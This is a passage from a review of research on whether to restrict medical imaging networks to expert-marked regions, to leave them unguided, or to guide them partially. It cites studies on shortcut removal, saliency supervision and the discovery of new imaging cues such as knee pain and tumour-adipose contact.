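Ross and colleagues tested their gradient penalty on Decoy MNIST, a version of a standard collection of handwritten digits. They added a grey square, four pixels wide, to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's brightness was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so it was 180 for a 3 and 80 for a 7. In the test images, the brightness was random.

Their network had a test accuracy of 96% on the original digits. With the squares added, it reached 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and penalised the gradient there, test accuracy returned to its original level. This was an ideal case for a mask because they knew exactly where they had put the shortcut and could exclude it without covering any of the digit.

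They also restored the accuracy without a mask by training a second network to avoid the pixels the first had relied on most. Repeating the procedure gives a series of models that use different cues. Expert knowledge is still needed, but it is used after training, to choose between the models.

A mask can also reduce the amount of training data a network needs. In their five-by-five colour images, either a corner rule or a top-row rule gives the right answer. With a penalty on every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 images. Without the penalty, it needed almost 10,000.

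Penalising the corners had the opposite effect. It forced the network to learn the top-row rule, and accuracy was lower than with unguided training until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest the top-row rule is harder to learn. With four colours, four corners can match in only 4 ways, but three pixels can all differ in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways. Similarly, a network barred from using a metal token might need more chest films to learn what pneumonia looks like.

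### Faces, irises and chest X-rays

The CYBORG method, which trains a network to match its heat map to a map of human markings, provides evidence from real images. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, tried it on three tasks:

- **Faces.** The network had to tell real photographs from computer-generated ones. It trained on 1,821 images that online workers had marked. The test set had 700,000 images, and the fake ones came from six generators, at least five of which had produced none of the training images.
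- **Irises.** The network had to tell live eyes from abnormal samples, including attempts to fool an iris scanner with a printed picture, an artificial eye or a patterned contact lens. The 765 training images and their markings came from Boyd, Bowyer and Czajka (2021), in *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning*. They had asked 150 people at their university, none with special training, to highlight at least five regions that supported their decision.
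- **Chest X-rays.** The network had to decide whether a film showed any abnormality. For the 1,988 training films, the human maps came from an eye tracker that recorded where radiologists looked while they dictated their reports.

The online workers who marked the faces were right only 69.2% of the time, although people in an earlier experiment without marking did no better than chance. Boyd and colleagues take this as evidence that the method does not need experts.

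The researchers trained three kinds of network ten times each. To find out how much the human maps contributed, they also replaced those maps with others. The table shows the AUC, averaged over the three kinds.

| Map used in training | Faces | Irises | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unguided) | 0.536 | 0.881 | 0.735 |
| Human markings or gaze | 0.696 | 0.922 | 0.757 |
| Automatic outline of the face, iris or lung area | 0.587 | 0.897 | 0.741 |
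| Plain blob in the centre | 0.729 | 0.863 | 0.734 |
| Random noise | 0.611 | 0.888 | 0.716 |
| Human map reversed | 0.559 | 0.825 | 0.498 |

Human maps beat the automatic outlines with every network on every task. For faces, the researchers also tried a finer automatic map of the eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and ears, but it reached only 0.661, below the human maps. They conclude that people contribute information specific to each image, beyond the general location of the organ.

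The iris and chest results fit this conclusion, since neither a blob nor noise worked nearly as well as the human maps there. The face results fit it less well, because a plain blob in the centre beat the human markings with all three networks. Boyd and colleagues explain that they had aligned and cropped the faces, so the blob covered roughly the features that people mark. But random noise also beat unguided training on faces, and so did the reversed maps with two of the three networks. So part of the gain seems to come from adding almost any penalty, which can stop a network from fitting a small training set too closely.

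Training with the human maps also had an advantage in tuning. For each network and task, the researchers used validation images to choose the best of five penalties and 19 weights, a search that unguided training did not need. With a single setting for all networks and tasks, the averages were 0.621, 0.911 and 0.752, which are still gains, though smaller. The chest films for training and testing came from the same collection, so that result shows better accuracy from few images but doesn't show protection against a change of hospital.

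A more recent experiment with the same 765 iris images is less favourable to hand markings. In *VISER*, Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026) left one type of abnormal eye image out of training, tested the network on that type, and repeated this for all seven types. With the threshold set to reject 1% of live eyes, the unguided network missed 77.8% of the abnormal images on average. Networks trained with hand markings missed 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points more. Eye tracking helped. The best version missed 10.6 points fewer than the unguided network, although it did worse on printed pictures of contact lenses. Dowling and colleagues suggest that gaze records subtle visual cues that people leave out when marking regions by hand.

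### When images are scarce

Supporters expect steering to help most where there are few images, as with rare diseases or new ways of fooling a scanner. Boyd and colleagues tested how many more images unguided models needed to match CYBORG's accuracy. They needed 2.4 to 2.6 times as many for irises and 5.3 to 6.1 times as many for chest X-rays. For faces, even ten times as many were not enough. The eye tracker recorded radiologists while they wrote their normal reports, so the researchers argue that collecting the extra information required no extra effort from the doctors.

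The saving in images matters less when ordinary images are plentiful. Six times the chest training set is about 12,000 films, and the collection that set was drawn from has 377,110 images. A hospital with an archive of that size could get the same improvement by training on more of its films, but not for a disease with only a few hundred recorded cases.

### Describing the disease in words

To save experts' time, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, ask them only for a short description of each class, and a vision-language model does the rest. Starting with a network that has already trained without guidance, they proceed as follows:

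1. They select the training images on which the network is most confident. Shortcuts are usually easy to learn, so these images are more likely to contain one.
2. They compute a heat map for each image and divide it into clusters.
3. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, compares each cluster with the image and the expert's description, and judges whether the cluster covers anything relevant.
4. The rejected clusters become the mask, and the network trains further with the 2017 gradient penalty.

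One experiment used 1,000 knee X-rays, and the task was to recognise arthritis. In the training images, a letter L or R, like the tags that hospitals use, appeared on 50% of the healthy knees but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones. In the test images, the letters were equally common in both. With GPT-4o as the language model, the method raised accuracy in the worst-performing group of images by 16 percentage points without lowering overall accuracy. The gain depended on how well the language model judged the clusters. It was 9 points with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which judged 42% of them correctly, 16 with GPT-4o (87%) and 20 with GPT-5 (100%).

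The network's freedom to use unexpected cues depends on how well the language model can identify the relevant parts of an image. It could not identify which parts of a knee matter, so it rejected only the clusters containing the letter and left any unexpected cue in the joint available. On photographs of skin, it rejected everything outside the lesion. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that experts may struggle to describe patterns they have learned intuitively.

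*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a way to find shortcuts without an expert describing them. The method splits the internal numbers of an X-ray network into 12,288 features and keeps the 120 that best separate X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. A language model then rates how likely each feature is to be a false cue. Because the method acts on features rather than regions of the image, it could target a chest drain that lies across the lung, which a lung mask would leave visible. The knowledge would still come from outside the training images, as supporters of steering say it must, but no doctor would have to mark anything.

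### Trust and responsibility

Supporters also argue that doctors will not, and should not, rely on a model that bases its predictions on cues that make no medical sense to them. Faruqui and Dubey (2026) write in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* that relying on irrelevant cues makes even accurate models less trustworthy in practice, and they recommend building the explanation into training.

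Someone also has to answer for the decision. *Generalist Multimodal LLMs Gain Biometric Expertise via Human Salience* (2026) notes that programs generally detect fake faces, irises and other biometric samples better than people do, but that in court cases the law leaves the final judgement to a human expert. An expert could defend a conclusion based on a cloudy patch in the lung much more easily than one based on a faint change nobody can explain, even if that change is a real sign of disease.

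There is little direct evidence that steering earns doctors' trust. Koebler and colleagues showed heat maps from before and after their training to 18 people who knew medical imaging but had a background in data science. They found the later maps closer to their expectations in 86% of cases. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) reports that region supervision raised the AUC from 0.869 to 0.892, and adds that establishing clinical trust would take a study with radiologists.

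### If experts mark the wrong place

Experts can mark the wrong place or miss part of the evidence. The usual reply is that a penalty doesn't have to be absolute, and Ross and colleagues left the excluded pixels in the image for this reason. The iris experiments offer some support for softer methods. Blurring the unmarked regions, as Boyd, Bowyer and Czajka had done, gave AUCs of 0.883 to 0.891. CYBORG's penalty leaves the image intact and gave AUCs of 0.917 to 0.929.

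Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning To Focus*, penalize the network only when its heat map is brighter on average outside the mask than inside it. They chose this rule to protect useful context, and they report consistent gains on eight medical datasets.

The rule can also miss shortcuts. Suppose a film has 100 squares, 40 of them in the lungs, and the heat map averages 0.3 there. If the faint change outside the lungs fills five squares at a brightness of 0.8, and the other outside squares are dark, the outside average is 4/60, or about 0.07, and there is no penalty. If a metal token fills one square at full brightness instead, the outside average is only 1/60, or about 0.02, so the network could depend heavily on the token without any penalty.

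Stronger penalties have the opposite weakness. When Boyd and colleagues reversed the human maps, the AUC on chest X-rays fell from 0.735 without guidance to 0.498, no better than guessing. Real masks are rarely so wrong, but the result shows that a network can ignore pixels even when they are left in the image.

Another response is to choose better people to mark the images. *AutoSIGHT* (2025) describes a system that estimates people's expertise from their eye movements, so that training can use the gaze of the most skilled. This should make the maps of known signs more accurate, but it would not add an undiscovered sign such as the faint change in the tissue.

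## The case for letting the model find its own cues

Supporters of unguided training argue that a mask can only record what experts already know. If a disease leaves a trace in a part of the image that nobody thought to mark, a model restricted to the mask will never use it. *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* adds that experts are poorly equipped to find new signs, because current dogma can narrow the hypotheses they consider and because diseases may be too complex for them to understand fully.

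One argument is that a model that sees the whole image can still use any rule based only on the marked pixels, by ignoring the rest. So for a given group of patients, the best rule for the whole image is at least as accurate as the best rule for the marked part, and more accurate if the unmarked part adds any information. But supporters of steering point out that training on limited data may not find the best rule, and that the best rule for one hospital's patients may fail at another.

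Supporters of unguided training also argue that a cue may be real even if it makes no medical sense today, because accepted medical theory has been wrong before. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes two examples. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of a cancerous breast as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Doctors also gave heart attack patients drugs to prevent irregular heartbeats, but the drugs turned out to increase deaths.

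A mask limits where a model looks, but the labels can also limit which cues it learns. A network trained to reproduce radiologists' grades is penalized whenever it responds to a sign they missed, even if the sign is inside the mask. The best-known example of an unexpected cue came from a study that changed the labels.

### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Osteoarthritis wears down the joints. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade may miss something inside the knee. The answer affects treatment, because surgery and physiotherapy can help only with causes in the knee.

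Doctors usually grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and dates from 1957. In Science Friday's *Can An Algorithm Explain Your Knee Pain?* (2021), the doctor and health researcher Ziad Obermeyer traces the knowledge of arthritis behind this scale to studies of coal miners in Lancashire, England. He argues that signs learned from a largely white and male population may miss causes of pain in other people.

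Obermeyer and a team led by Emma Pierson tested this using X-rays from 4,172 patients who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. The patients had also answered questions about pain during activities such as straightening the knee, which gave each knee a score from 0 (worst) to 100. The team trained a network to predict this score from the X-ray. In Obermeyer's words, it "learns from the patient's experience of pain", and not necessarily from the doctor's knowledge. Each observation in the data was one knee at one visit. The team developed the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 observations from the other 1,295.

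Experts did have some influence on the training, through a second part of the loss:

L = (Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σ_j (C_j − Ĉ_j)²

Y is the patient's pain score and Ŷ is the network's prediction of it. The C_j are 19 features that radiologists had graded, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade and the size of bone spurs, and the Ĉ_j are the network's predictions of those. The second part, weighted by λ, encouraged the network to learn the known signs, but nothing penalised the network for using other signs or any part of the image.

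To measure how much of the racial gap each kind of severity score explained, the researchers fitted this equation to the test data:

pain score = a + b × (1 if the patient is Black, 0 otherwise) + c × severity

The size of b is the gap that remains between Black and other patients whose X-rays have the same severity score.

| Severity score in the equation | Remaining gap (points) | Share of the gap explained |
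|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – |
| Radiologists' standard grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 | 43% |

The 95% confidence intervals were 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The network also explained more of the pain gap between richer and poorer patients (32% against the grade's 16%) and between those with and without a college degree (30% against 8%).

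Although the model's score accounted for much of the average gap in pain between the two groups, it was a poor guide to how much an individual knee would hurt. It explained 16% of the variance in pain scores, compared with 10% for the standard grade, so most of the differences between knees remained unexplained.

The network used information beyond the known signs. The 19 graded features explained 73% of the variance in its predictions, but adjusting for them did not weaken the relationship between the predictions and pain. The researchers also considered less interesting explanations, such as body weight or the clinic where the patient had enrolled, and concluded that these could not account for the result.

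They then retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with networks trained on equally large groups that included them. The network trained without Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for the others. Learning from patients' reports therefore helped even when the training data included no Black patients, but about half of the network's ability to explain the gap depended on including them. An unguided model trained on too narrow a population can have blind spots much like those of the Lancashire studies.

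The researchers could not say which features of the knee the network was using. A heat map, made by covering one region of the X-ray at a time, showed that the predictions depended mainly on the gap between the bones and the area around it, where a doctor would also look. The other knee had some influence too. The researchers had included both knees because a difference between them might indicate pain, and this improved the predictions slightly. A mask around the painful knee would have removed that small benefit but probably kept most of the new cue.

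The study did not compare networks with and without a mask, so it is better evidence for training on patients' reports than for letting a model look anywhere. Obermeyer suggests identifying the cue by finding pairs of X-rays that look the same to a radiologist but that the network scores differently. Doctors could then compare the patients' MRI scans, or try to work out what differs between the two X-rays.

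An unidentified cue could still affect treatment. The researchers estimated that 11% of Black patients' knees would be candidates for replacement surgery under a rule that requires severe pain and a high grade on the standard scale. Replacing the grade with the network's score, while keeping the total number of knees classed as severe the same, would raise this to 22%. They call this analysis speculative, because they did not observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would benefit.

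### Signs in the tissue around a tumour

In the knee study, the new cue was probably an unexpected pattern in the expected place. Other networks have found cues in places doctors do not usually examine for the same task. Many of these cases come from pathology, where doctors diagnose cancer by looking at thin slices of tissue under a microscope.

*Computational pathology definitions, best practices, and recommendations for regulatory guidance* (Abels, Pantanowitz and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from early breast cancer. A network could estimate the grade of a lesion from the connective tissue next to it. Pathologists know that a tumour changes the surrounding tissue, but they may not use those changes in a diagnosis. Abels and colleagues hope that once a network has revealed such a feature, engineers can build a simpler program to measure it, which doctors may accept more easily.

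Yamamoto, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Automated acquisition of explainable knowledge from unannotated histopathology images*, gave their networks even less guidance. They wanted to predict whose prostate cancer would recur after surgery. The standard guide is the Gleason score, which pathologists assign based on the cancer's growth pattern. The researchers instead used autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from that list. Nobody marked the cancer on the slides. The method produced 100 features from 100 patients' slides, and simpler models used these features to predict recurrence in other patients.

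| AUC for recurrence within a year | Original hospital (742 patients) | Two other hospitals (95 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Gleason score | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Automatic features | 0.820 | 0.845 |
| Both together | 0.842 | 0.884 |

A pathologist then examined the image patches that best represented the features. Some showed the growth patterns used in Gleason scoring, which the networks had found without being trained to look for them. Others showed cancer-free connective tissue, which pathologists do not usually evaluate in prostate samples. This tissue tended to be dense in patients whose cancer returned and loose in the rest.

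This advantage over doctors may be smaller than it appears in the table. The confidence intervals for the Gleason score and the automatic features overlap, and one of the automatic features showed a cancer-free edge of the removed tissue. Doctors already check that edge, but it is not part of the Gleason score, so some of the improvement may come from information doctors already have. The connective tissue is a better candidate for an unexpected cue, and a mask drawn tightly around the cancer would have excluded it.

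### A sign that people could learn

The best-documented unexpected cue comes from research on bowel cancer. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) used slides from 3,652 cases to develop a network that predicts which patients will die of the disease. Its AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 on 1,239 further cases and 0.69 on 738 cases from later years. Nine standard facts about the patient and tumour, such as age and how far the cancer had spread, explained only 18% of the variance in the network's scores.

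To find out what else the network was using, the researchers had a second network sort patches of the slides into 200 groups by appearance. The amounts of tissue in these groups explained 73% to 80% of the variance. The group with the highest risk scores showed small clusters of tumour cells next to fat, which the researchers named the tumour-adipose feature. When shown 200 patches, two pathologists and three people without pathology training recognised the feature with accuracies from 87% to 95.5%.

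Pathologists in Germany had independently noticed a similar sign, in which tumour cells at the edge of the cancer touch fat cells. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. Direct contact appeared in 66.9% of 175 published patches with the network's feature and in none of 125 patches without it. In most of the other patches with the feature, a little tissue or inflammation separated the tumour from the fat. The network's feature was not associated with worse survival among patients whose tumours had no direct contact with fat, so the pathologists' narrower definition may be more useful.

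A good deal of evidence now links the sign to survival. In *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026) combined seven groups totalling 5,932 patients. After adjustment for factors such as cancer stage, patients with direct contact were dying of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others at any given time. All the studies used existing records retrospectively, and Reitsam had led or co-led three of the six that supplied the data. In *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, a separate network linked a similar mixture of fat, inflammation and occasional tumour cells to spread to the lymph nodes.

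Supporters of unguided training can fairly claim this as a real cue that a network found and people then learned to see, although people also found it without a network. Wulczyn and colleagues had also partly restricted where their network could look. A separate network first outlined the tumour, and the researchers tried widening the outline by different amounts to include nearby tissue. The survival network performed substantially better when restricted to these regions than when it used all the tissue on the slide. Fat touching the tumour was close enough to be included, but an equally useful sign far from the tumour would have been missed.

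### Glaucoma without the optic disc

A direct way to test whether useful information lies outside the expected place is to remove that place from the images. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it mainly at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc* (Hemelings, Elen and colleagues, 2021) used 13,551 photographs of the back of the eye from 3,592 people. The researchers covered the disc with black circles of various sizes and trained a new network for each size. If they had instead tested a network trained on whole photographs, any loss of accuracy might have come from the unfamiliar black circle rather than the missing disc.

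The AUC was 0.94 with whole photographs and 0.87 with a circle 60% as wide as the photograph, more than twice the disc's average diameter. On 1,200 photographs from another collection, the corresponding AUCs were 0.87 and 0.80. Hemelings and colleagues think the networks detected thinning in the layer of nerve fibres that spreads out from the disc. Doctors know about this thinning, but can see it in photographs only after about half of the layer has gone.

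Age may also explain part of the result. Glaucoma was much more common among the older patients, and the back of the eye shows signs of ageing, so a network could have estimated a patient's age and used it to predict the disease. Hemelings and colleagues think this happened only to a limited degree, because the networks performed better than one would expect from the relation between age and glaucoma.

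They also ran the experiment in reverse, covering everything except a circle around the disc. Once the visible circle was 20% as wide as the photograph, showing more of the eye did not significantly improve detection. So although the information outside the disc was enough to detect most cases, nearly all of it duplicated what the disc showed. Masking everything outside the disc would have reduced accuracy only a little for these patients. It could reduce accuracy more for very short-sighted people, whose discs are hard to assess, but the researchers did not have the data to test this.

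### Searching beyond the published signs

*Glyph* (2026) describes a program that looks for unexpected cues more systematically, by extracting possible risk signs from abdominal scans and laboratory tests. To find out which signs were new, the researchers had an AI agent search 342,647 publications for signs already linked to 21 future health outcomes. They then compared predictions from the published signs alone with predictions that also used the program's findings, using test data from the original site and one other.

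The program found several signs that were missing from the published list for a form of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood. They included an enlarged spleen, low blood cell counts and a pattern around the liver and bile ducts that the researchers could not characterise. Any radiologist can recognise an enlarged spleen, but its link to later heart failure was new. An expert asked to mark the parts of an abdominal scan that help predict this disease might easily have left out the spleen.

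### Patterns with no particular place

Some predictions do not seem to depend on any one part of the image. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97 and age with an average error of 3.26 years. Researchers had not previously thought that eye photographs could reveal some of what the networks predicted.

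The researchers then made 100 heat maps for each prediction and showed them to three eye doctors, who did not know what the networks were predicting. The doctors ticked every feature each map highlighted, so the rows below can add up to more than 100%.

| Prediction | Blood vessels | Optic disc | Nothing specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| Sex | 71% | 78% | 50% |
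| Diastolic blood pressure | 29% | 5% | 97% |
| Body mass index | 1% | 6% | 99% |

For diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two numbers in a reading) and body mass index, the attention maps were uniform or highlighted the border of the photograph. Poplin and colleagues suggest that the information may be spread across the whole image. The evidence for this is weak, because the maps came from smaller networks trained for the purpose, not from the networks that made the best predictions. A map with no clear focus could also mean that the method failed to locate the cue. Whatever cue the network used for body mass index explained only 13% of the variance.

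The network predicts sex more accurately, and researchers have since identified part of the cue. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, women's photographs have more green and blue, their optic discs are more oval, and one of their arteries runs closer to the centre of vision. A model using only such known measurements reached an AUC of 0.779 in young adults. Although the two studies had different participants, the gap between this and the 0.97 reached by Poplin and colleagues' network suggests that the network also used other cues.

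It is still unclear where the rest of the information lies. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained another model for the task in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that the centre of vision was important to its predictions. In a similar model from another team, the optic disc was important. Korot and colleagues' model learned from 175,825 photographs. It was 86.5% accurate on photographs from the same source and 78.6% accurate on photographs from elsewhere, so part of what it learned may have been specific to the first collection.

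Poplin and colleagues also predicted heart attacks and other major cardiac events over the next five years. The network's AUC was 0.70 from the photograph alone, about the same as the 0.72 of a standard European risk calculator. Adding the network's prediction to the calculator left its AUC at 0.72. The photographs could therefore help estimate this risk when a patient has had no blood test, but there was no sign that they added new information about the heart. Only 105 patients in the test had such an event, so it could have missed a small improvement.

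### Which of these cues a mask can suppress

The effect of a mask depends on where the unexpected cue is.

| Unexpected cue | Example | Effect of a mask around the known signs |
|---|---|---|
| In an unexpected place | Cancer-free tissue in prostate samples | Can remove it completely |
| An unexpected pattern in the expected place | The unidentified cue in knee X-rays | Usually leaves it available |
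| A diffuse pattern with no particular place | Body mass index from eye photographs | Weakens it but rarely removes it |

Whether a place counts as expected depends on how finely the experts mark the image. An outline around the whole knee includes any new pattern in the joint. If experts mark only the bone spurs and the narrowest part of the gap between the bones, a new pattern elsewhere in the joint falls outside the mask. The training method also matters. CYBORG compares the heat map with human markings cell by cell, so it can discourage a network from using an unmarked corner of the joint. A penalty that acts only outside a generous outline leaves the network free to use that corner.

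Masking a chest film can make a diffuse pattern harder to detect. Suppose the pattern is equally strong everywhere on the film, each region has its own independent noise, and the whole film gives an AUC of 0.70. Averaging over a larger area reduces the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the area. A lung mask that keeps 40% of the film reduces this ratio to √0.4, or 63%, of its original value. If the scores follow a bell curve, the AUC falls to about 0.63, and the model loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. In a real film, neighbouring regions share much of their noise, so the loss would probably be smaller.

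The same calculation applies to diffuse shortcuts, such as the traces of the source hospital that Zech and colleagues found across most of a chest X-ray. A mask is therefore not very effective against a diffuse shortcut, but it also does relatively little harm to a real cue that is diffuse.

### Freedom does not guarantee discovery

A model that is free to use a faint cue may still not learn it. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Biomedicine Discovery*, argue that the dominant, familiar patterns in medical images hide subtle new ones. Their method for counteracting this found more new categories while generally preserving the known ones. In the pneumonia example, an unguided network might learn the cloudy patches and the metal token so easily that it never learns the faint change.

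Methods that detect anything unusual, without labels for particular diseases, have a similar weakness. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, by Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, reviews their use on images of the retina. The methods could find signs that doctors already knew, but they were better at finding those with strong contrast and clear structure. Less distinct abnormalities, the ones doctors are most likely to have missed, were still difficult to detect.

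People can also miss a real discovery when they check the model after training. *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* recommends using heat maps to make sure that a model relies on biologically plausible structures and not on artefacts. This test is sensible for known signs, but if researchers had applied it to the prostate networks before anyone had examined the patches, they could have dismissed the networks' use of cancer-free tissue as a mistake.

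## The case for partial guidance

People often know that one cue is false without knowing whether another is real. A radiologist can be certain that the metal token has nothing to do with pneumonia but not know whether a faint change outside the lungs means anything. Supporters of partial guidance want to use human knowledge only to rule out known errors or suggest useful signs, and to leave the model free to use the rest of the image.

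### Ruling out only the known errors

The simplest form of partial guidance uses an existing method, the 2017 gradient penalty. Engineers can mark only the corner containing the token as irrelevant, instead of everything outside the lungs. Training then penalizes the network for using the token but not for using the faint change.

Ross and colleagues tested this kind of narrow penalty on a table of 100 rows. Each row combined 30 measurements of a breast tumour with four measurements of an iris flower, and both sets helped to predict the label. A network trained without guidance was 92% accurate on average, but only 81% accurate when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test rows. When they penalised the network during training for relying on the flower measurements, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them, and the researchers did not have to decide which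 of the 30 tumour measurements mattered.

Another option is to edit the false cue so that it stops predicting the label, which leaves the network free to use anything else in the picture. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, pasted birds onto photographs of land or water and added a watermark to some of the pictures. In the training images, both the background and the watermark usually matched the type of bird. Alavi grouped the test images by which of the two was misleading. With unguided training, accuracy in the worst group was 66.5%. It rose to 93.4% when the training images had random backgrounds, and to 98.2% when the watermark was random too.

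Exempting the signs experts know and mildly penalizing everything else spares engineers from having to name the false cue, but the model may still rely on it. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) tests this approach on simulated data with two known causes of the outcome, two unknown causes and one shortcut. Suppose the shortcut always equals the sum of the two unknown causes in the training data. The model then makes the same predictions whether it gives each unknown cause a weight of 1 or gives the shortcut alone a weight of 1.

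- A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights is 2 for the unknown causes and 1 for the shortcut, so training prefers the shortcut.
- A penalty on the sum of the squared weights is lowest when the shortcut has a weight of 2/3 and each unknown cause has 1/3, so the model still relies heavily on the shortcut.

In the experiments, both penalties failed when the shortcut was correlated with the unknown causes. One method succeeded, but the researchers had given it the information that the shortcut had almost no effect on the outcome (0.001, compared with 1 for every other variable). When the shortcut was correlated only with the known causes, all the penalties worked in a linear model but not in a neural network. A general penalty is therefore a poor substitute for knowing which cue is false.

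### Judging the model's own heat maps

People may find it easier to recognise an error than to predict one. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, first train a network without guidance and make a Grad-CAM map for each training image. They then ask online workers a simple question, such as whether the highlight is mainly on the bird. Further training adds one of two penalties, depending on the answer:

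- if the workers approved the map: Σ M′(1 − M)
- if they rejected it: Σ M′M

M is the original heat map, M′ is the network's heat map during training, and the sum runs over all pixels. The first penalty encourages the network to keep using the places it used before, while the second discourages it from using them and leaves it free to look anywhere else.

The method was tested on Waterbirds, a standard image collection in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background rose from 28% to 72%. This accuracy reached 47% with rejections alone and 67% with approvals alone.

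Rejections are closer to the idea of partial guidance, since they only rule things out. Approvals work more like a mask, because they penalise the network for using any place that the original network did not use. Most of the improvement seems to depend on the penalty for approved maps, which is more restrictive, but the comparison is uneven because that penalty had 50 times the weight. The question put to workers also limits what the network can learn. They had to say whether the highlight was on the bird, so they would reject a real cue in the background.

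### Suggesting signs without forbidding others

Human knowledge can also guide a network without dictating which cues it uses. The knee-pain network, for example, had to predict radiologists' gradings as well as pain. Such side targets may help when there are few images, but they don't remove shortcuts. A chest network that also had to predict cloudiness could learn to recognise it and still use the metal token to predict pneumonia.

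Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, combine human marks with a second signal that needs no human input. Their network looks for four conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and produces a separate attention map for each. The loss is:

L = L_CE + α L_HA + β L_DAL

L_CE is the classification loss. L_HA is lower when the attention map for a condition overlaps more with the area that radiologists marked. L_DAL measures how similar the maps for different conditions are:

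L_DAL = average of |A_i · A_j| / (‖A_i‖ ‖A_j‖), over all pairs of conditions i and j

A_i is the attention map for condition i, written as a list of numbers. The similarity between two maps is 1 if they are bright in exactly the same places and 0 if they have no bright places in common. This penalty pushes the network to use different evidence for each condition, without specifying where to find it.

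The researchers trained each version five times on 3,025 films and tested it on 553 others. The last column of the table gives the Matthews correlation between predicted and true labels, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses.

| Training | AUC | Fall in AUC from validation to test (points) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither penalty | 0.881 | 2.5 | 0.575 |
| Human marks only | 0.884 | 2.5 | 0.563 |
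| Separate maps only | 0.893 | 1.4 | 0.565 |
| Both | 0.893 | 1.5 | 0.583 |

Shu and colleagues argue that relying only on human guidance can make attention too rigid, while training without it may encourage shortcuts, so the two should be balanced. Their results support this only weakly. Adding human marks to the separate maps did not change the AUC. It raised the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 67.6% to 69.4%, but scores varied by about as much between runs. The validation and test films also came from the same collection, so the experiment could not show whether any version would perform better at a new hospital.

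Keeping the maps separate has drawbacks. Two diseases can leave signs in the same part of the lung, but the penalty discourages a network from using that part for both. The penalty would also allow the network to use the metal token for one condition, as long as it used something else for the other three.

### Learning the mask from the task

ALIGN, a method from Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, does without human marks altogether. It trains two networks in turn, a classifier and a smaller network that draws a mask for each image. The mask has values between 0 and 1, and its network minimises this loss:

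L_mask = (f(x · M) − f(x · (1 − M)) − 1)² + λ₁ · size + λ₂ · roughness

f is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class, x is the image and M is the mask. If f is 0.9 for the part of the image inside the mask and 0.2 for the rest, the first term is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A good mask therefore contains whatever the classifier needs to identify the class, and the other two terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier then learns to give correct answers and to match its Grad-CAM map to the mask.

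Hong, Chen and colleagues developed the method because ready-made masks can be poor. They compared their learned masks with masks from SAM, an earlier version of the segmentation model mentioned above, on four collections of everyday photographs. On all four, training with SAM's masks gave lower accuracy than training without masks, by up to 2.65 percentage points. The learned masks raised accuracy by 1.3 and 0.8 points on two of the collections and made almost no difference on the other two.

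Models were also trained on each of the four collections and tested on the other three. ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training in eight of the 12 combinations and less accurate in four. Its average accuracy was 65.9%, against 64.6% for ordinary training. The largest gain was 6.6 points and the largest loss was 7.6.

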